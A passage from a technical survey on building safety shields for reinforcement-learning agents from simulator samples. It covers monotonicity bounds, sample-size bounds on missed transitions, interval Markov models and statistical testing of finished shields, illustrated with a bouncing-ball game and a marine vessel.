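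A bounce reverses part of the order. Consider a cell from 0.20 to 0.22 m with velocities from −5.00 to −4.98 m/s, where every bounce has a factor of 0.85. All balls in this cell bounce within the control period. At the end of the period, the ball from the lower left corner is rising at 3.968 m/s and the one from the upper right corner at 4.022 m/s, but velocities across the whole cell range from 3.954 to 4.036 m/s. The balls that rise fastest afterwards are those that start highest and fall fastest. A program that relied on the usual two corners would miss the velocity interval from 3.94 to 3.96 m/s, which contains the slowest balls.

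Mixed monotonicity handles such cases. *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems* (2019) calls a map g mixed-monotone if there is a function h(x, y) of two states that increases with x, decreases with y and satisfies h(x, x) = g(x). The image of a box with lower corner a and upper corner b then lies between h(a, b) and h(b, a), so two evaluations of h bound the whole image.

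For this bounce, h calculates the new velocity from the height of its first argument and the velocity of its second. It calculates the new height from its second argument alone, because a ball that starts higher or falls more slowly hits the ground later and has less time to rise again. The two evaluations give heights from 0.248 to 0.262 m and the correct range of velocities. The resulting box touches ten cells, eight of which are true successors. The same h works for any cell whose balls all bounce within the control period at more than about 2.2 m/s. For slower impacts, some of the dependencies change direction, so h has to change.

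The random bounce factor fits into the same scheme, since a larger factor increases both the height and the velocity. The program computes the outcomes for the lower limit, 0.85, and the upper limit, 0.97. The box between them contains every possible outcome, including those that a few sampled values would miss. But in the example the box touches 152 cells, and about half of them are not actual successors, because the box also includes combinations that cannot occur together, such as a great height with a low velocity.

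Finding h is often the difficult part. *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020) reports that every continuous-time system is mixed-monotone and has a unique function h that gives the tightest boxes. However, *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (2020) notes that the time needed to evaluate this function may grow exponentially with the number of variables, in which case a looser one may be preferable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes constructing h from bounds on the partial derivatives or from knowledge of the particular system, neither of which comes from running a black-box simulator.

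Plain monotonicity is easier to use with a black box, but the user needs a reason to believe it holds, because no finite number of simulations can confirm it. A single pair of simulations in the wrong order refutes it. If it holds, even randomly placed samples give guaranteed bounds, because every state between two sampled states in the order must end between their end points. Samari and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Makdesi and colleagues that uses this property to enclose every monotone function consistent with the data, even with bounded disturbances.

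### False arrows and missing arrows

Samari and colleagues divide guarantees from data into three classes. Statistical guarantees require independent random samples and allow a small probability of error. Lipschitz guarantees can exclude errors over the whole state space, but they need a valid constant and many samples. Structural guarantees need less data if the system is known to have a property such as monotonicity. Evenly spaced sampling without a Lipschitz constant or known structure, as in the 2023 shields, fits none of these classes. Set-based reachability with JuliaReach requires a full model, so this classification does not cover it.

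The effects of false arrows spread through the safety game as those of missing arrows do, but they make the solver remove safe cells instead of keeping unsafe ones. In the earlier game with four speed bands, the exact shield keeps the vehicle safe in bands A and B. If an over-approximation adds an arrow from B to C under *brake*, both actions in B may lead to C, which is unsafe, so the solver removes B. If it also adds a false arrow from A to B under *brake*, the solver removes A as well, and the vehicle has no shield.

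The user can see this kind of failure because the initial state has no permitted action, and can then try a finer grid or a smaller time step, as Brorholt and colleagues did with JuliaReach. False arrows can also leave a shield that works but blocks harmless actions, which reduces the agent's performance. By contrast, a sampled shield with a missing arrow may seem correct until the agent takes an unsafe action.

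Because the two errors have opposite effects, the exact shield for a grid lies between the sound shield and the sampled one, provided that all three start from the same labels. Brorholt and colleagues compared their two shields for the ball and found that they largely agreed, with the JuliaReach shield slightly more conservative. The exact shield must match them wherever they agree, so any mistakes in the sampled shield can only be in the small areas where they differ. This is much stronger evidence than a million safe runs with a random agent, but it took 41 hours and applies only to this model and grid.

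Because of the same relation, running the sampling method first saves work. If sampling finds no shield, no sound method can find one on that grid. If it finds one, a sound method needs to check only the actions that the sampled shield permits. The sound method removes those that may lead outside the safe cells and repeats this until nothing changes. Brorholt and colleagues list formally verifying finished shields as future work.

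## How many samples bound the missed successors

Without a Lipschitz constant or an order among the states, no number of simulations can prove that the recorded successor cells are complete. If the sample points are random, though, the user can bound the missed mass, which is the share of a cell whose next state falls outside all recorded successors. The bound depends on the accuracy μ, the largest missed mass the user will accept, and the confidence 1 − δ, the probability that the random draws keep the missed mass within μ.

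### One cell and one action

Suppose a program draws M independent points from a cell and simulates the same action from each, and that there are at most k possible successor cells. Each simulation ends in one of these successors, with fixed but unknown probabilities. The missed mass is the total probability of the successors that no simulation reached.

Take any group of successor cells whose combined probability exceeds μ. One simulation avoids the group with a probability below 1 − μ, and all M simulations avoid it with a probability below (1 − μ)ᴹ. If the missed mass exceeds μ, the missed cells form such a group. Nobody knows beforehand which group it will be, but k cells form only 2ᵏ groups, so

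P(missed mass > μ) ≤ 2ᵏ(1 − μ)ᴹ.

Since 1 − μ is at most e^(−μ), the right-hand side is no larger than δ if

M ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / μ.

In the earlier example with unit squares, only 0.2% of the starting cell led to the rarest of the five successors, and about 2,300 random points had a 99% chance of finding it. With k = 5, μ = 0.2% and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 4,000 points. The number is higher because we don't know which cells are rare.

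The user needs to know only how many successor cells are possible, k, and not which ones. But this number has to come from knowledge of the system. A program that has recorded four successors can't set k to four on that basis, because the samples may have missed others.

The argument doesn't require a deterministic system. If the simulator draws new random numbers for every run, the missed mass is an average over starting points and random outcomes. But the runs must be independent draws from the cell. Coshy's 20 repetitions from one sample point all share that point, so they don't count as 20 independent draws.

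### All cells at once

The safety game uses the records of all cells and actions, so the bound has to hold for all of them together. Let P be the number of pairs of a cell and an action. If the bound fails for each pair with probability at most δ/P, the chance that it fails for any of them is at most δ. This step, called the union bound, is valid even if the failures depend on each other. Each pair then needs

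M ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(P/δ)) / μ

samples. Confidence is cheap because it enters through a logarithm. At μ = 0.1, a δ ten times smaller costs only 23 more samples per pair, and so does a grid with ten times as many cells. Each additional possible successor costs seven. Accuracy is expensive, since halving μ doubles M.

### A vessel with 3,375 cells

Devonport and colleagues use this sample size in their 2021 algorithm, which samples each cell at random. They assume nothing about the dynamics, so any cell in the grid might be a successor, and k is the total number of cells.

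Devonport and colleagues describe the result with a weakened form of a standard relation between a finite model and the system it represents. In the standard form, every action in the finite model corresponds to an action of the real system, and wherever the real system goes, the finite model has a successor that represents the new state. A controller for the finite model therefore also works on the real system. The weakened form requires the successors to match only "probably approximately". For each cell and input, the samples must, with probability at least 1 − δ/P, record enough successors that a state drawn at random from the cell moves to one of them with probability at least 1 − μ. The standard relation is the limiting case in which μ and δ approach zero.

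Devonport and colleagues use the example of a marine vessel that has to reach a dock within two minutes without hitting either of two obstacles. Its state consists of two coordinates and a heading, and the controller sets the forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate every 5 seconds. With 15 intervals per dimension and four values per input, there are 3,375 cells and 64 combined inputs, which make 216,000 cell-input pairs. They chose μ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, so there is at most a one-in-a-million chance that any pair has a missed mass above 10%.

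The formula gives M = 23,655 samples. Only 261 of them are due to the confidence and the number of pairs, and the rest are due to the large k. The total is about 5.1 billion simulations. Building the finite model took 18 hours, and computing the controller took four minutes. The controller can complete the task from more than 92% of the state space.

The paper justifies its sample size with an inequality that is too strong. It states that M samples are enough for the observed frequency of every possible set of cells to lie within μ of its true probability, in either direction, but this generally takes more samples. For example, with μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the inequality gives M = 300 for a single set. If the set's true probability is one half, its frequency among 300 samples misses that value by more than 0.01 about two thirds of the time, rather than 5%. For the vessel, a standard two-sided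 bound (Hoeffding's inequality) would require about 118,000 samples per pair. The algorithm doesn't need a two-sided bound, though. By construction, none of its samples falls outside the recorded cells, and the argument about groups of missed cells is enough for this case, so the figure of 23,655 is correct.

Devonport and colleagues note that additional information about the system could greatly reduce the number of samples needed. For example, the vessel's input limits alone mean that, without disturbances, it can move at most 0.93 units of length and turn at most half a radian in 5 seconds, so it can reach at most 175 cells.

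| What the user knows beforehand | k | Samples per pair | Simulations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,375 | 23,655 | 5.1 billion |
| Top speed and turning rate | 175 | 1,474 | 318 million |
| At most nine successors | 9 | 324 | 70 million |

At the same speed, the simulations in the last row would take about 15 minutes instead of 18 hours.

If nothing is known about the system, even a better proof couldn't halve the number of samples the formula requires. Suppose that 3,374 of the cells each have a 1 in 12,400 chance of being the next one, and that the one other cell has the remaining probability. After 12,400 simulations, each rare cell has a 37% chance of not having appeared, so the missed mass is about 10%. A user who can't rule out such a system needs more than 12,400 samples per pair, which is over half of what the formula gives.

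### Judging the record by its size

Most cells will have few successors, even if the user can't know this beforehand. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti's scenario approach, a theory of making decisions from random samples, can take advantage of this. Each sample, or scenario, imposes a constraint, and the method selects the best decision that satisfies all the constraints. The theory bounds the probability that this decision violates the constraint imposed by a new scenario.

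Recording successors fits this scheme. The decision is a set of cells. Each simulation adds the constraint that the set must contain the cell where the simulation ended, and the best decision is the smallest set that satisfies every constraint. A new simulation violates the decision if it ends outside the set, so the probability of a violation is the missed mass.

In the original theory, the important quantity is the number of support constraints. A sample is a support constraint if the decision would change without it. A convex optimisation problem with d variables has at most d of them, however many samples there are. Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 that for such problems the probability of a violation exceeds μ with a chance of at most

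Σ (M choose i) · μⁱ(1 − μ)ᴹ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

This binomial tail is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in M tosses of a coin that shows heads with probability μ.

The theorem applies to successor cells if each possible cell has its own variable, so d = k. But it needs more samples than the argument about groups. For the vessel, it requires 445 per pair instead of 324 if k is nine, and about 38,000 instead of 23,655 if k is 3,375. The theorem's bound must also hold for problems that have d support constraints whatever the samples are. Here, two simulations that end in the same cell make each other redundant, so most samples aren't support constraints.

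This redundancy is a problem for the theory because removing either one of the two simulations alone changes nothing, but removing both does. Later versions of the theory therefore use the complexity of the decision, which is the smallest number of the samples that would have led to the same decision. For one cell and action, this is the number s of recorded successors, since one simulation per recorded cell is enough.

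A simple bound based on s follows from another count of groups. Pick any s of the M samples and record only their successors. If this record has a missed mass above μ, the other M − s simulations all end inside it with a probability below (1 − μ)ᴹ⁻ˢ. There are (M choose s) ways to pick the samples. Dividing the permitted failure probability δ equally among the M possible values of s then gives

μ(s) = 1 − (δ / (M · (M choose s)))^(1/(M − s)).

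For the vessel, with δ/P in place of δ, 765 samples give an accuracy of 0.1 for every pair that turns out to have nine recorded successors. A pair with 18 needs about 1,200. The user no longer has to know k, and the pairs with nine need only a thirtieth of the original number of samples. However, the user has to fix M before drawing, because the formula doesn't account for the added chance of error from drawing until the result looks good enough.

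### Whole runs as samples

Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2022), in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, use observed complexity to build finite models of systems without inputs. Each sample is a whole run from a random state instead of a single step. The program records the region of the state space that the run visits at each step, then cuts this list into overlapping windows of fixed length, which become the states of the finite model. One window can follow another if the end of the first matches the beginning of the second. A violation is a new run that contains a window absent from all the sampled runs.

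The complexity is now the smallest number of runs that together contain every recorded window. Finding this number exactly can be difficult, but any overestimate is also valid, and a simple greedy algorithm finds a close one.

The bound needs a correction when a controller chooses the inputs. In *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024) draw both the starting state and the input sequence at random. Their bound then applies to random inputs, but a controller might choose precisely the sequence that leads to an unrecorded window. They therefore multiply the bound by the number of possible input sequences. The full factor is needed in the worst case, where each bad starting state has only one bad sequence.

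They tested this on a problem in which a weak car has to gain momentum in a valley before it can climb a hill. They simulated a million runs of five decisions, each lasting 50 time steps. The runs contained 1,283 different windows, and 633 of the runs were enough to cover them all. At 99.9% confidence, the probability of a new window under random inputs was at most 0.075%. The simple formula given earlier would give a looser bound of 0.53%. Multiplying the 0.075% bound by the 32 possible input sequences raises it to 2.4%.

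They also tried training a policy by reinforcement learning with 50,000 of the million runs, then checking it with the rest. Once the policy is fixed, there is no choice of inputs, so the multiplication is unnecessary. The bound was 1.4%, and the car reached the top 39 time steps sooner on average.

Multiplying by the number of action sequences is a serious obstacle for a shield, because a shield leaves the agent free to choose. The ball has two actions, so the number of sequences doubles at every decision. Even a million runs without a surprise can't bring the bound for random inputs below about 0.0007% at 99.9% confidence. After 18 decisions, or less than two seconds of play, the product exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. The method is therefore better suited to checking a particular agent under its shield than to certifying the shield for all agents.

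Samples of single steps have no such factor, since the program simulates each action separately. But they support conclusions about only one step at a time, so Coppola and colleagues object to chaining them together as the 2021 paper does. The survey by Samari and colleagues also places a 2024 paper by Coppola, Peruffo, Lindemann and Mazo in this line of work. That paper combines the scenario approach with conformal prediction, another way to derive probability bounds from samples without knowing their distribution.

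### What 16 points per cell would show

Brorholt and colleagues used far fewer points in 2023. They built their shield for the ball, with a granularity of 0.01 and n = 4, from 16 points for each of 7.2 million pairs. These statistical bounds don't apply because the points form a lattice, but 16 random points would have been too few for a useful bound anyway.

At 99% overall confidence, the permitted failure probability per pair is 0.01 / 7.2 million, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. If a share q of a cell leads to some successor, all 16 points miss that successor with probability (1 − q)¹⁶, which falls to the permitted level only when q reaches 72%. So the bound couldn't rule out that, somewhere on the grid, the samples had missed a successor reached from most of a cell.

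This bound is what we can prove from 16 samples without any knowledge of the dynamics. The actual shield can miss fewer successors, because neighbouring balls stay close together in free flight, and a lattice does much better there than the bound suggests. The difficulty also comes largely from the number of pairs. For a single pair, 16 random points have a 99% chance of finding any given successor reached from at least a quarter of the cell.

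The test with 100 million states did use random points, so it reliably estimates the average missed mass. But on the grid with granularity 0.01, it has only about 11 test steps per pair, even fewer than 16.

The published computing times give a rough estimate of how long a useful bound for every pair would take. Going from n = 4 to n = 16 on this grid added 1.7 billion simulations and 37.5 minutes, or about 770,000 simulations per second. If no cell has more than nine successors, bounding the missed mass at 1% with 99% overall confidence requires 2,664 random points per pair, which would take about 7 hours for the whole grid. A bound of 0.1% would take about 69 hours. The sound computation with JuliaReach took 41 hours and leaves no missed mass in the model. When the equations are available, strict statistical bounds may therefore not be worth the computing time, but the sound computation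 isn't possible with only a black-box simulator.

A separate test makes the bound cheaper. The program can first record successors in any way it likes, for example with a lattice, and then draw M new random points for each pair. Because the record is already fixed, there is only one possible group of missed cells, so the factor 2ᵏ disappears. If none of the new points leads outside the record, the missed mass is at most μ with the required confidence as long as

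M ≥ ln(P/δ) / μ.

For the vessel, this takes 261 points per pair instead of 23,655, in addition to the points used to build the record. For the ball, it takes about 2,040 at μ = 1%, however many successors the cells have. If some of the new points lead outside the record, the user can add the cells they reach, which can only lower the missed mass, and calculate a weaker bound from how many points led outside.

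### From arrows to probabilities

The safety game treats a successor reached from a millionth of a cell the same as one reached from half of it. Nazeri and colleagues instead estimate how likely each transition is. Their finite model is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition's probability has a lower and an upper limit. Badings and colleagues later turned this approach into the tool DARSY.

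To bound the probability that an action leads from a cell to a target cell, the program simulates M steps with random disturbances. It surrounds each end point with a Lipschitz margin that covers where the cell's other states would end up, then counts how many margins lie entirely inside the target and how many touch it. If 600 out of 1,000 lie inside and 700 touch it, the probability from any state in the cell should be roughly between 60% and 70%. The Clopper-Pearson formula (1934) widens this range to allow for sampling error.

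If no margin touches the target, its lower limit is zero, but its upper limit isn't. With a permitted error of β′ for the interval, the upper limit is

1 − (β′/2)^(1/M),

which comes from the same calculation as the share of a cell that M random points can miss. A possible successor that never appeared therefore stays in the model with a small probability, whereas the sampled safety game ignores it completely.

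The solver then looks for the policy with the best worst case. At each step the controller picks an action, and an opponent picks the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow. The resulting policy has a lower bound on its probability of succeeding, for example by reaching a goal without entering an unsafe region. Both Nazeri and colleagues and Badings and colleagues use the union bound to make all intervals hold at once.

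For their car in a maze, Nazeri and colleagues allow an error of 0.05/10,000 per interval. Since the final model has 8,199 transitions, they conclude that all of it is correct with at least 95% confidence. The count of 8,199 looks too low, because for each of a cell's nine parts, the program computes intervals for 121 inputs and keeps the input that looks best, which favours intervals with lucky errors. A union bound over every interval it might choose from would cover up to 23 million. Because the number of samples grows only logarithmically with the number of intervals, this requires about 1.6 times as many samples for the same upper limit on an unseen target.

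Badings and colleagues avoid a similar problem by using two independent batches of samples. If every cell on the grid kept its small upper limit, the opponent could combine thousands of these limits into a large probability of disaster. DARSY therefore uses a small first batch to find a box of likely successors, calculates the intervals from a second batch, and treats any transition out of the box as a failure. As in the separate test, the first batch determines the record, and the second is used to measure how much the record leaves out.

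In the benchmarks, all simulations for a cell start at its centre. The samples measure only the effects of chance, and the Lipschitz constant covers the other starting states.

Badings and colleagues tested DARSY on 13 tasks with ten systems, at 99.9% confidence. Some of the results for the basic interval model were:

| Task | Cells | Bound with 1,000 samples per pair | With 10,000 | With 100,000 | Time to build the largest model |
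|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep two temperatures in range | 144 | 76.8% | 97.3% | 99.7% | 2.4 s |
| Keep four temperatures in range | 20,736 | 61.7% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 23 min |
| Drive a car up a hill | 250,500 | 5.5% | 77.0% | 97.4% | 17 min |
| Steer a vehicle with three state variables | 127,500 | 35.6% | 91.8% | 99.1% | 55 min |
| Swing up a pendulum, Gaussian disturbances | 40,200 | 0% | 0% | 62.2% | 4 min |

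The low bounds in the first column are mostly due to the small number of samples. The policy for the car on the hill succeeded in all of 1,000 simulated runs, even when its lower bound was 5.5%. Its model has about 32 million transitions, so the permitted error per interval is tiny, and 1,000 samples can't rule out a 2.5% chance of leaving the box at each decision. With 10,000 samples this falls to 0.25%, and with 100,000 to 0.025%. Each of the three bounds for this task is close to the probability that the car stays in the box for 105 to 117 decisions at the corresponding risk. A task with many decisions therefore needs many samples per transition, even if nothing dangerous happens.

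Gaussian disturbances cause further trouble because they are unbounded and spread the end points over many cells. In one temperature task with about 1,000 cells, each pair has around 370 possible successors. Even with 100,000 samples, the upper limit for an unseen target is about 0.02%, and 370 such limits let the opponent redirect almost 8% of the probability. The bound for this task stayed at zero. A variant of DARSY also calculates intervals for blocks of neighbouring cells, so a rarely visited block gets one small limit instead of the sum of many. This raised the bound for the temperature task to 73.8% and for the pendulum from 62.2% to 74.3%. It made little difference in most other tasks, and the solver took several times as long.

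The benchmarks also show that simulation has become much faster. The largest model for the car on the hill required 75 billion simulated steps, which took 17 minutes on a laptop. At that speed, the 5.1 billion simulations for the vessel would take just over a minute, and meeting the ball's strict bound of 0.1% would take about 45 minutes instead of 69 hours. Reaching this speed requires a simulator that can process large batches of states at once, which an engineering team's existing simulator may not support.

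DARSY can't replace the shield for the ball. It produces a single policy, while a shield leaves the agent a choice of actions, and DARSY's safety tasks cover a fixed number of decisions. DARSY also needs a finite Lipschitz constant, which the ball's dynamics lack because of the bounces. The missed-mass bound applies to the ball because it doesn't assume continuity.

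## Why confidence in the abstraction is not almost-sure safety

The finite model of the marine vessel has a confidence of 99.9999%. This is the probability, over the random draw of samples, that no pair of a cell and an input has a missed mass above 10%. That is a much weaker claim than saying the vessel is safe. The vessel's safety depends on that 10%, on the number of decisions in a run and on where in each cell the run arrives, and raising the confidence changes none of these.

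### Four claims about safety

People mean different things when they call a shield safe:

| Claim | For the ball |
|---|---|
| Every run is safe | No permitted sequence of swings and bounces ever leads to a dead ball |
| Runs are safe with probability one | The ball can die only through coincidences that have probability zero |
| Runs of a given length are safe with probability at least p | The ball survives at least 99.9% of two-minute games |
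| The data support such a claim with confidence 1 − δ | If one repeated the whole procedure many times, at most a share δ of the repetitions would give a false bound |

Safety in every run and safety with probability one differ only in runs that together have probability zero. In 2022, Coppola and colleagues gave an example with a system that acts on numbers between 0 and 1. It halves each number, then adds ½ if the original number was at or below a small threshold λ. The cells are (½, 1], (¼, ½], (⅛, ¼], (1/16, ⅛] and [0, 1/16]. The number 0 moves to ½, which lies in the cell (¼, ½], and no other number in the lowest cell moves into that cell. A random draw has probability zero of picking exactly 0, so random sampling can't be expected to find this transition between the two cells, however long it continues.

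Safety with probability one is much stronger than a high chance of surviving a run of fixed length. If a ball has at least a 0.1% chance of dying in every two-minute stretch, whatever its state at the start of that stretch, it has less than a 50% chance of surviving a full day and will eventually die with probability one.

For some models, a safety claim can be true only for runs of limited length. Coshy accepts random disturbances with no upper limit, such as normally distributed gusts of wind. If a strong enough gust can push the system from any cell into an unsafe one, the exact game has no safe cells. Coshy may still produce a shield, because its simulations are very unlikely to include such a gust. The shield may be useful, but it exists only because the simulations missed some possible transitions, and running more of them can't make it safe with probability one.

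Confidence is a property of the sampling procedure, not of the system or of any single result, which is either right or wrong. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a procedure sound if the share of correct results over many repetitions is at least the stated confidence, whatever the true probability is.

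High confidence can lead to safety in every run if the user also knows a lower bound q on the share of a cell that leads to each of its true successors. With at most k successors per cell and P pairs, ln(kP/δ)/q random points per pair then find every successor with confidence 1 − δ. When they do, the record is complete and the theorem about exact arrows applies. On the ball's grid of 0.01 by 0.01, some free-flight successors come from only one eight-thousandth of a cell. Even if no share were smaller, 99% confidence with nine successors per cell would take about 181,000 random points per pair. The smallest share depends on how small a piece a grid line cuts off a cell's image, and the user can't determine it from a black-box simulator.

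### Errors over many decisions

Devonport and colleagues also prove a theorem about whole runs. If a controller meets its specification on the finite model, then with confidence 1 − δ, a run of m decisions on the original system meets it, up to the precision of the grid, with a probability of at least

(1 − μ)ᵐ.

At each decision, the next state lies in a recorded successor cell with probability at least 1 − μ. As long as it does, the finite model describes the run correctly. The theorem multiplies these probabilities.

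The vessel has two minutes and decides every five seconds, so it makes up to 24 decisions. With μ = 0.1, the guarantee is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. A vessel that arrives early has a better guarantee. But in the paper's example, the vessel starts near the left edge and needs at least eight decisions to reach the dock at top speed, so its guarantee is at most 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

These lower bounds treat every unrecorded step as a failure. Both example runs in the paper reach the dock, and the true missed mass is probably far below 10%. If no pair has more than nine recorded successors, the bound based on the size of the record gives μ = 0.48% from the same samples at the same confidence. The guarantee over 24 decisions then rises from 8% to 89%.

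To guarantee 99%, μ must fall to 0.042%. The original formula then requires 5.65 million samples per pair, or about six months of computing at the original speed. A user who knows beforehand that no cell has more than nine successors needs about 77,000 samples per pair, which would take two and a half days.

A 120 s ball game involves 1,200 decisions. With a missed mass of at most 0.1%, the formula guarantees only a 30% chance of a game without an unrecorded step. At 1%, the guarantee falls to about one in 170,000. For any fixed μ above zero, the guarantee approaches zero as the run gets longer, so the theorem can't support a claim that the system stays safe forever.

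A single bad cell is enough to cause the same problem. In the game with four speed bands, the sampled shield wrongly permits braking in band C. With a 0.2% risk per visit, a violation is 63% likely after 500 visits and 99% likely after 2,300. An agent that keeps returning to C will eventually fail with probability one.

Greater confidence doesn't prevent this. Suppose a more careful user draws 7,600 random points in C instead of nine. With two possible successors, the chance that the missed mass exceeds 0.2% is at most one in a million. But if only the fastest 0.02% of C leads to D, there is a 22% chance that all 7,600 points miss it. If they do, the user's bound is still correct, but the vehicle has a 63% chance of failing within 5,000 visits.

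### Where in a cell the run arrives

These calculations assume that the vehicle's speed is a fresh random draw on every visit. The 2021 theorem relies on the same assumption for every cell. Its probability for a run is defined by a product measure, which treats each step as an independent draw from the current cell's sampling distribution. But in a real run, the previous state and the action determine where in the cell the system arrives.

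The product can be far too high in the halving system. With λ = 0.001, only 1.6% of the lowest cell, [0, 1/16], leads to the highest cell, so nine random points in the lowest cell have an 86% chance of missing this transition. If they miss it and the record is otherwise complete, the formula gives at least an 84% chance that eleven steps contain no unrecorded transition. But every run makes this transition within eleven steps, because repeated halving takes every number below 0.001. The run then repeats the transition every ten steps.

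Coppola and colleagues also describe a simpler case, in which all runs from one cell arrive in a small part of the next cell and then enter an unsafe region. Runs from the rest of the second cell would be safe. Sampling points from the whole second cell therefore gives runs from the first cell some estimated chance of staying safe, although they have none.

The same can happen with the ball. If the player hits a ball that is falling slower than 4 m/s, the ball leaves the hammer at exactly 4 m/s and is falling at exactly 4.981 m/s at the next decision. On Coshy's grid, all these balls lie on one line through the cells with velocities from −5.00 to −4.98 m/s. The line has no area, so it adds nothing to the missed mass, and random points have zero probability of landing on it. Coshy's three velocities per cell (−5.00, −4.99 and just short of −4.98) miss it too. This is probably harmless, because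 the ball is in free flight and stays close to balls that start from nearby states. But the bound on the missed mass would still hold if every ball on this line died at the next decision.

This is why Coppola and colleagues object to chaining one-step samples. The one-step bound is still correct for a random point in the cell, but it doesn't apply to the states that a run visits.

A weaker result holds if the density of the run's states in a cell is nowhere more than c times the sampling density. The chance of an unrecorded step is then at most cμ per decision, and at most mcμ over m decisions. A vehicle that always arrives in the fastest tenth of C has c = 10, so the bound on its risk per visit is 2% instead of 0.2%. The result doesn't apply to the balls on the line, because no finite c is large enough for them.

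With some knowledge of the dynamics, a bound for short runs can also extend to longer ones. Coppola and colleagues study systems in which each step shrinks the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor. The set of states that lead to a missed transition can then grow only by a limited factor with each step back in time. In a linear example with three inputs, extending the bound from four decisions to five multiplied it by 11.4, from 1.2% to 14%.

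The linear example is also contracting, meaning that any two states move closer together under the same input. Every run reaches the central grid cell within five decisions and stays there, so later decisions add no new behaviour. A million simulated runs of five decisions therefore gave a bound for runs of any length. With 99.9999% confidence, at most 6.2% of the starting states can lead to behaviour missing from the finite model. The ball has neither property, because the hammer gives balls with different velocities the same velocity, and two balls in free flight don't approach each other.

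### Agents that look for reward

The agent's choices determine which cells a run visits and how often. If the vehicle earns a large reward in band C, as in the earlier example, the action that the shield permits by mistake is also the one that earns the most reward. An agent trained under the sampled shield therefore learns to alternate between *go* in B and *brake* in C. It visits C at every second decision, so it has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 decisions.

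This combination is likely wherever rewards are highest near a safety limit, as in several systems that Brorholt and colleagues tested in 2023, such as a car that has to follow another closely and an oil pump that should keep its volume low. Reinforcement learning favors actions that earn these higher rewards, and a wrongly permitted action can appear to be worth taking if its risk is too small to show up in training.

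Neither the 2023 paper nor the paper on Coshy measures how often trained agents use wrongly permitted actions. The test with 100 million states counted unrecorded steps, but from uniformly random states and under random actions. Repeating the count along a trained agent's runs would be easy, since the program only has to look up each observed step in the record. The rate of unrecorded steps could be much lower or much higher there than the average over the grid.

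### Testing the finished shield

The Aalborg group instead tests the finished shield by statistical model checking. They fix an agent, simulate N complete runs under the shield, count the unsafe ones and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of an unsafe run. Each run starts from a proper initial state and follows the model's dynamics from one decision to the next, so the test doesn't rely on the assumption about fresh draws. Unrecorded steps that do no harm also don't affect the result.

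If the true probability of an unsafe run is p, all N runs are safe with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. A two-sided interval with 99% confidence allows an error of 0.5% on each side, so its upper limit is the p for which (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.005, or

1 − 0.005^(1/N).

| Runs, all of them safe | Upper limit for the probability of an unsafe run |
|---|---|
| 30 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.53% |
| 10,000 | 0.053% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00053% |

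For large N the limit is about 5.3/N, so halving it takes twice as many runs. This limit comes from the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Budde and colleagues recommend. They warn that many tools use other methods, and the difference is large when a test finds no failures. The Wald interval, found in most textbooks, has a width calculated from the observed failures. With no failures, the width is zero, so ten safe runs would appear to prove perfect safety. The Okamoto bound is sound but much looser than Clopper-Pearson. For a million safe runs, it gives an upper limit of 0.16%, about 300 times the Clopper-Pearson limit.

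Budde and colleagues also show that a tester can't simply recalculate the Clopper-Pearson interval after every run and stop when it is narrow enough. The tester has to fix the number of runs beforehand or use a method that accounts for the repeated checks.

Some of the published figures don't match the stated numbers of runs. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues tested each shield for the ball over a million episodes. For cruise control, the voltage converter and the oil pump, they report that a run is safe with a probability of at least 99.9995%, which fits a million runs without a failure. For the ball, they report 99.9999%, which would take about 3.5 million safe runs even with generous rounding. This is probably a slip, perhaps from subtracting one in a million from one, and the correct figure for the ball is probably also 99.9995%.

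The paper on Coshy has an error in the other direction. For the agent trained under the ball's shield, Brorholt and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.00053 on the probability of an unsafe run, which is correct for 10,000 safe runs. But when they compare four models, also with no unsafe run in 10,000, they describe the shields as at least 99.47% safe. The formula gives 99.947%, so a digit is probably missing, although 99.47% would be correct for 1,000 runs.

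The number of tests also matters. The 2023 paper reports 20 shields without an unsafe run. Each upper limit has up to a 0.5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of the 20 is too low can be as high as 10%. To keep that chance at 0.5%, each limit would have to rise from 5.3 to 8.3 in a million.

### What a clean test covers

For the ball, an upper limit of 5.3 in a million per game corresponds to one death in about 262 days of play. This is strong evidence, but it applies only to the tested agent, distribution of starting states and run length.

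Multiplying the limit from a two-minute test by 30 doesn't give a valid limit for an hour, because each test run starts with a ball at rest between 7 and 10 m, and a ball that has been in play for two minutes may be in a much riskier state. The tester has to simulate hour-long runs instead. Changing the starting heights or training the agent further also requires a new test.

The restriction to one agent is the most serious, because a shield is supposed to work with any agent. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues chose an agent that acts at random, because a trained agent may have learned to act safely most of the time and would then challenge the shield less. The random agent found the fault in the ball's shield built with two sample points per dimension.

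For the ball, though, a random agent may be easier to protect than a trained one. The ball is in danger when it has too little energy, and a random agent swings at half of its opportunities. If the ball rises to 7 m, there are about twelve decisions at which a swing would add energy. A random agent declines to swing at all twelve only once in about 4,000 arcs, so the ball is rarely near the limit where the shield has to force a swing. With an agent that swings sparingly, the ball is near that limit much more often. More generally, if reaching a fault requires a sequence of twelve particular choices, a random agent with two actions reaches it once in about 4,000 attempts, while an agent rewarded for reaching it may learn to do so every time.

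The test of Coshy's shield for the ball used a trained agent, but for only 10,000 runs. Neither paper compares a random and a trained agent under the same shield. A harder test would train an agent under the shield and reward it for violations. If the agent found none, that would not prove the shield safe, but it would be better evidence that the shield works for other agents than the same number of runs with a random agent.

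### Guarantees that go further

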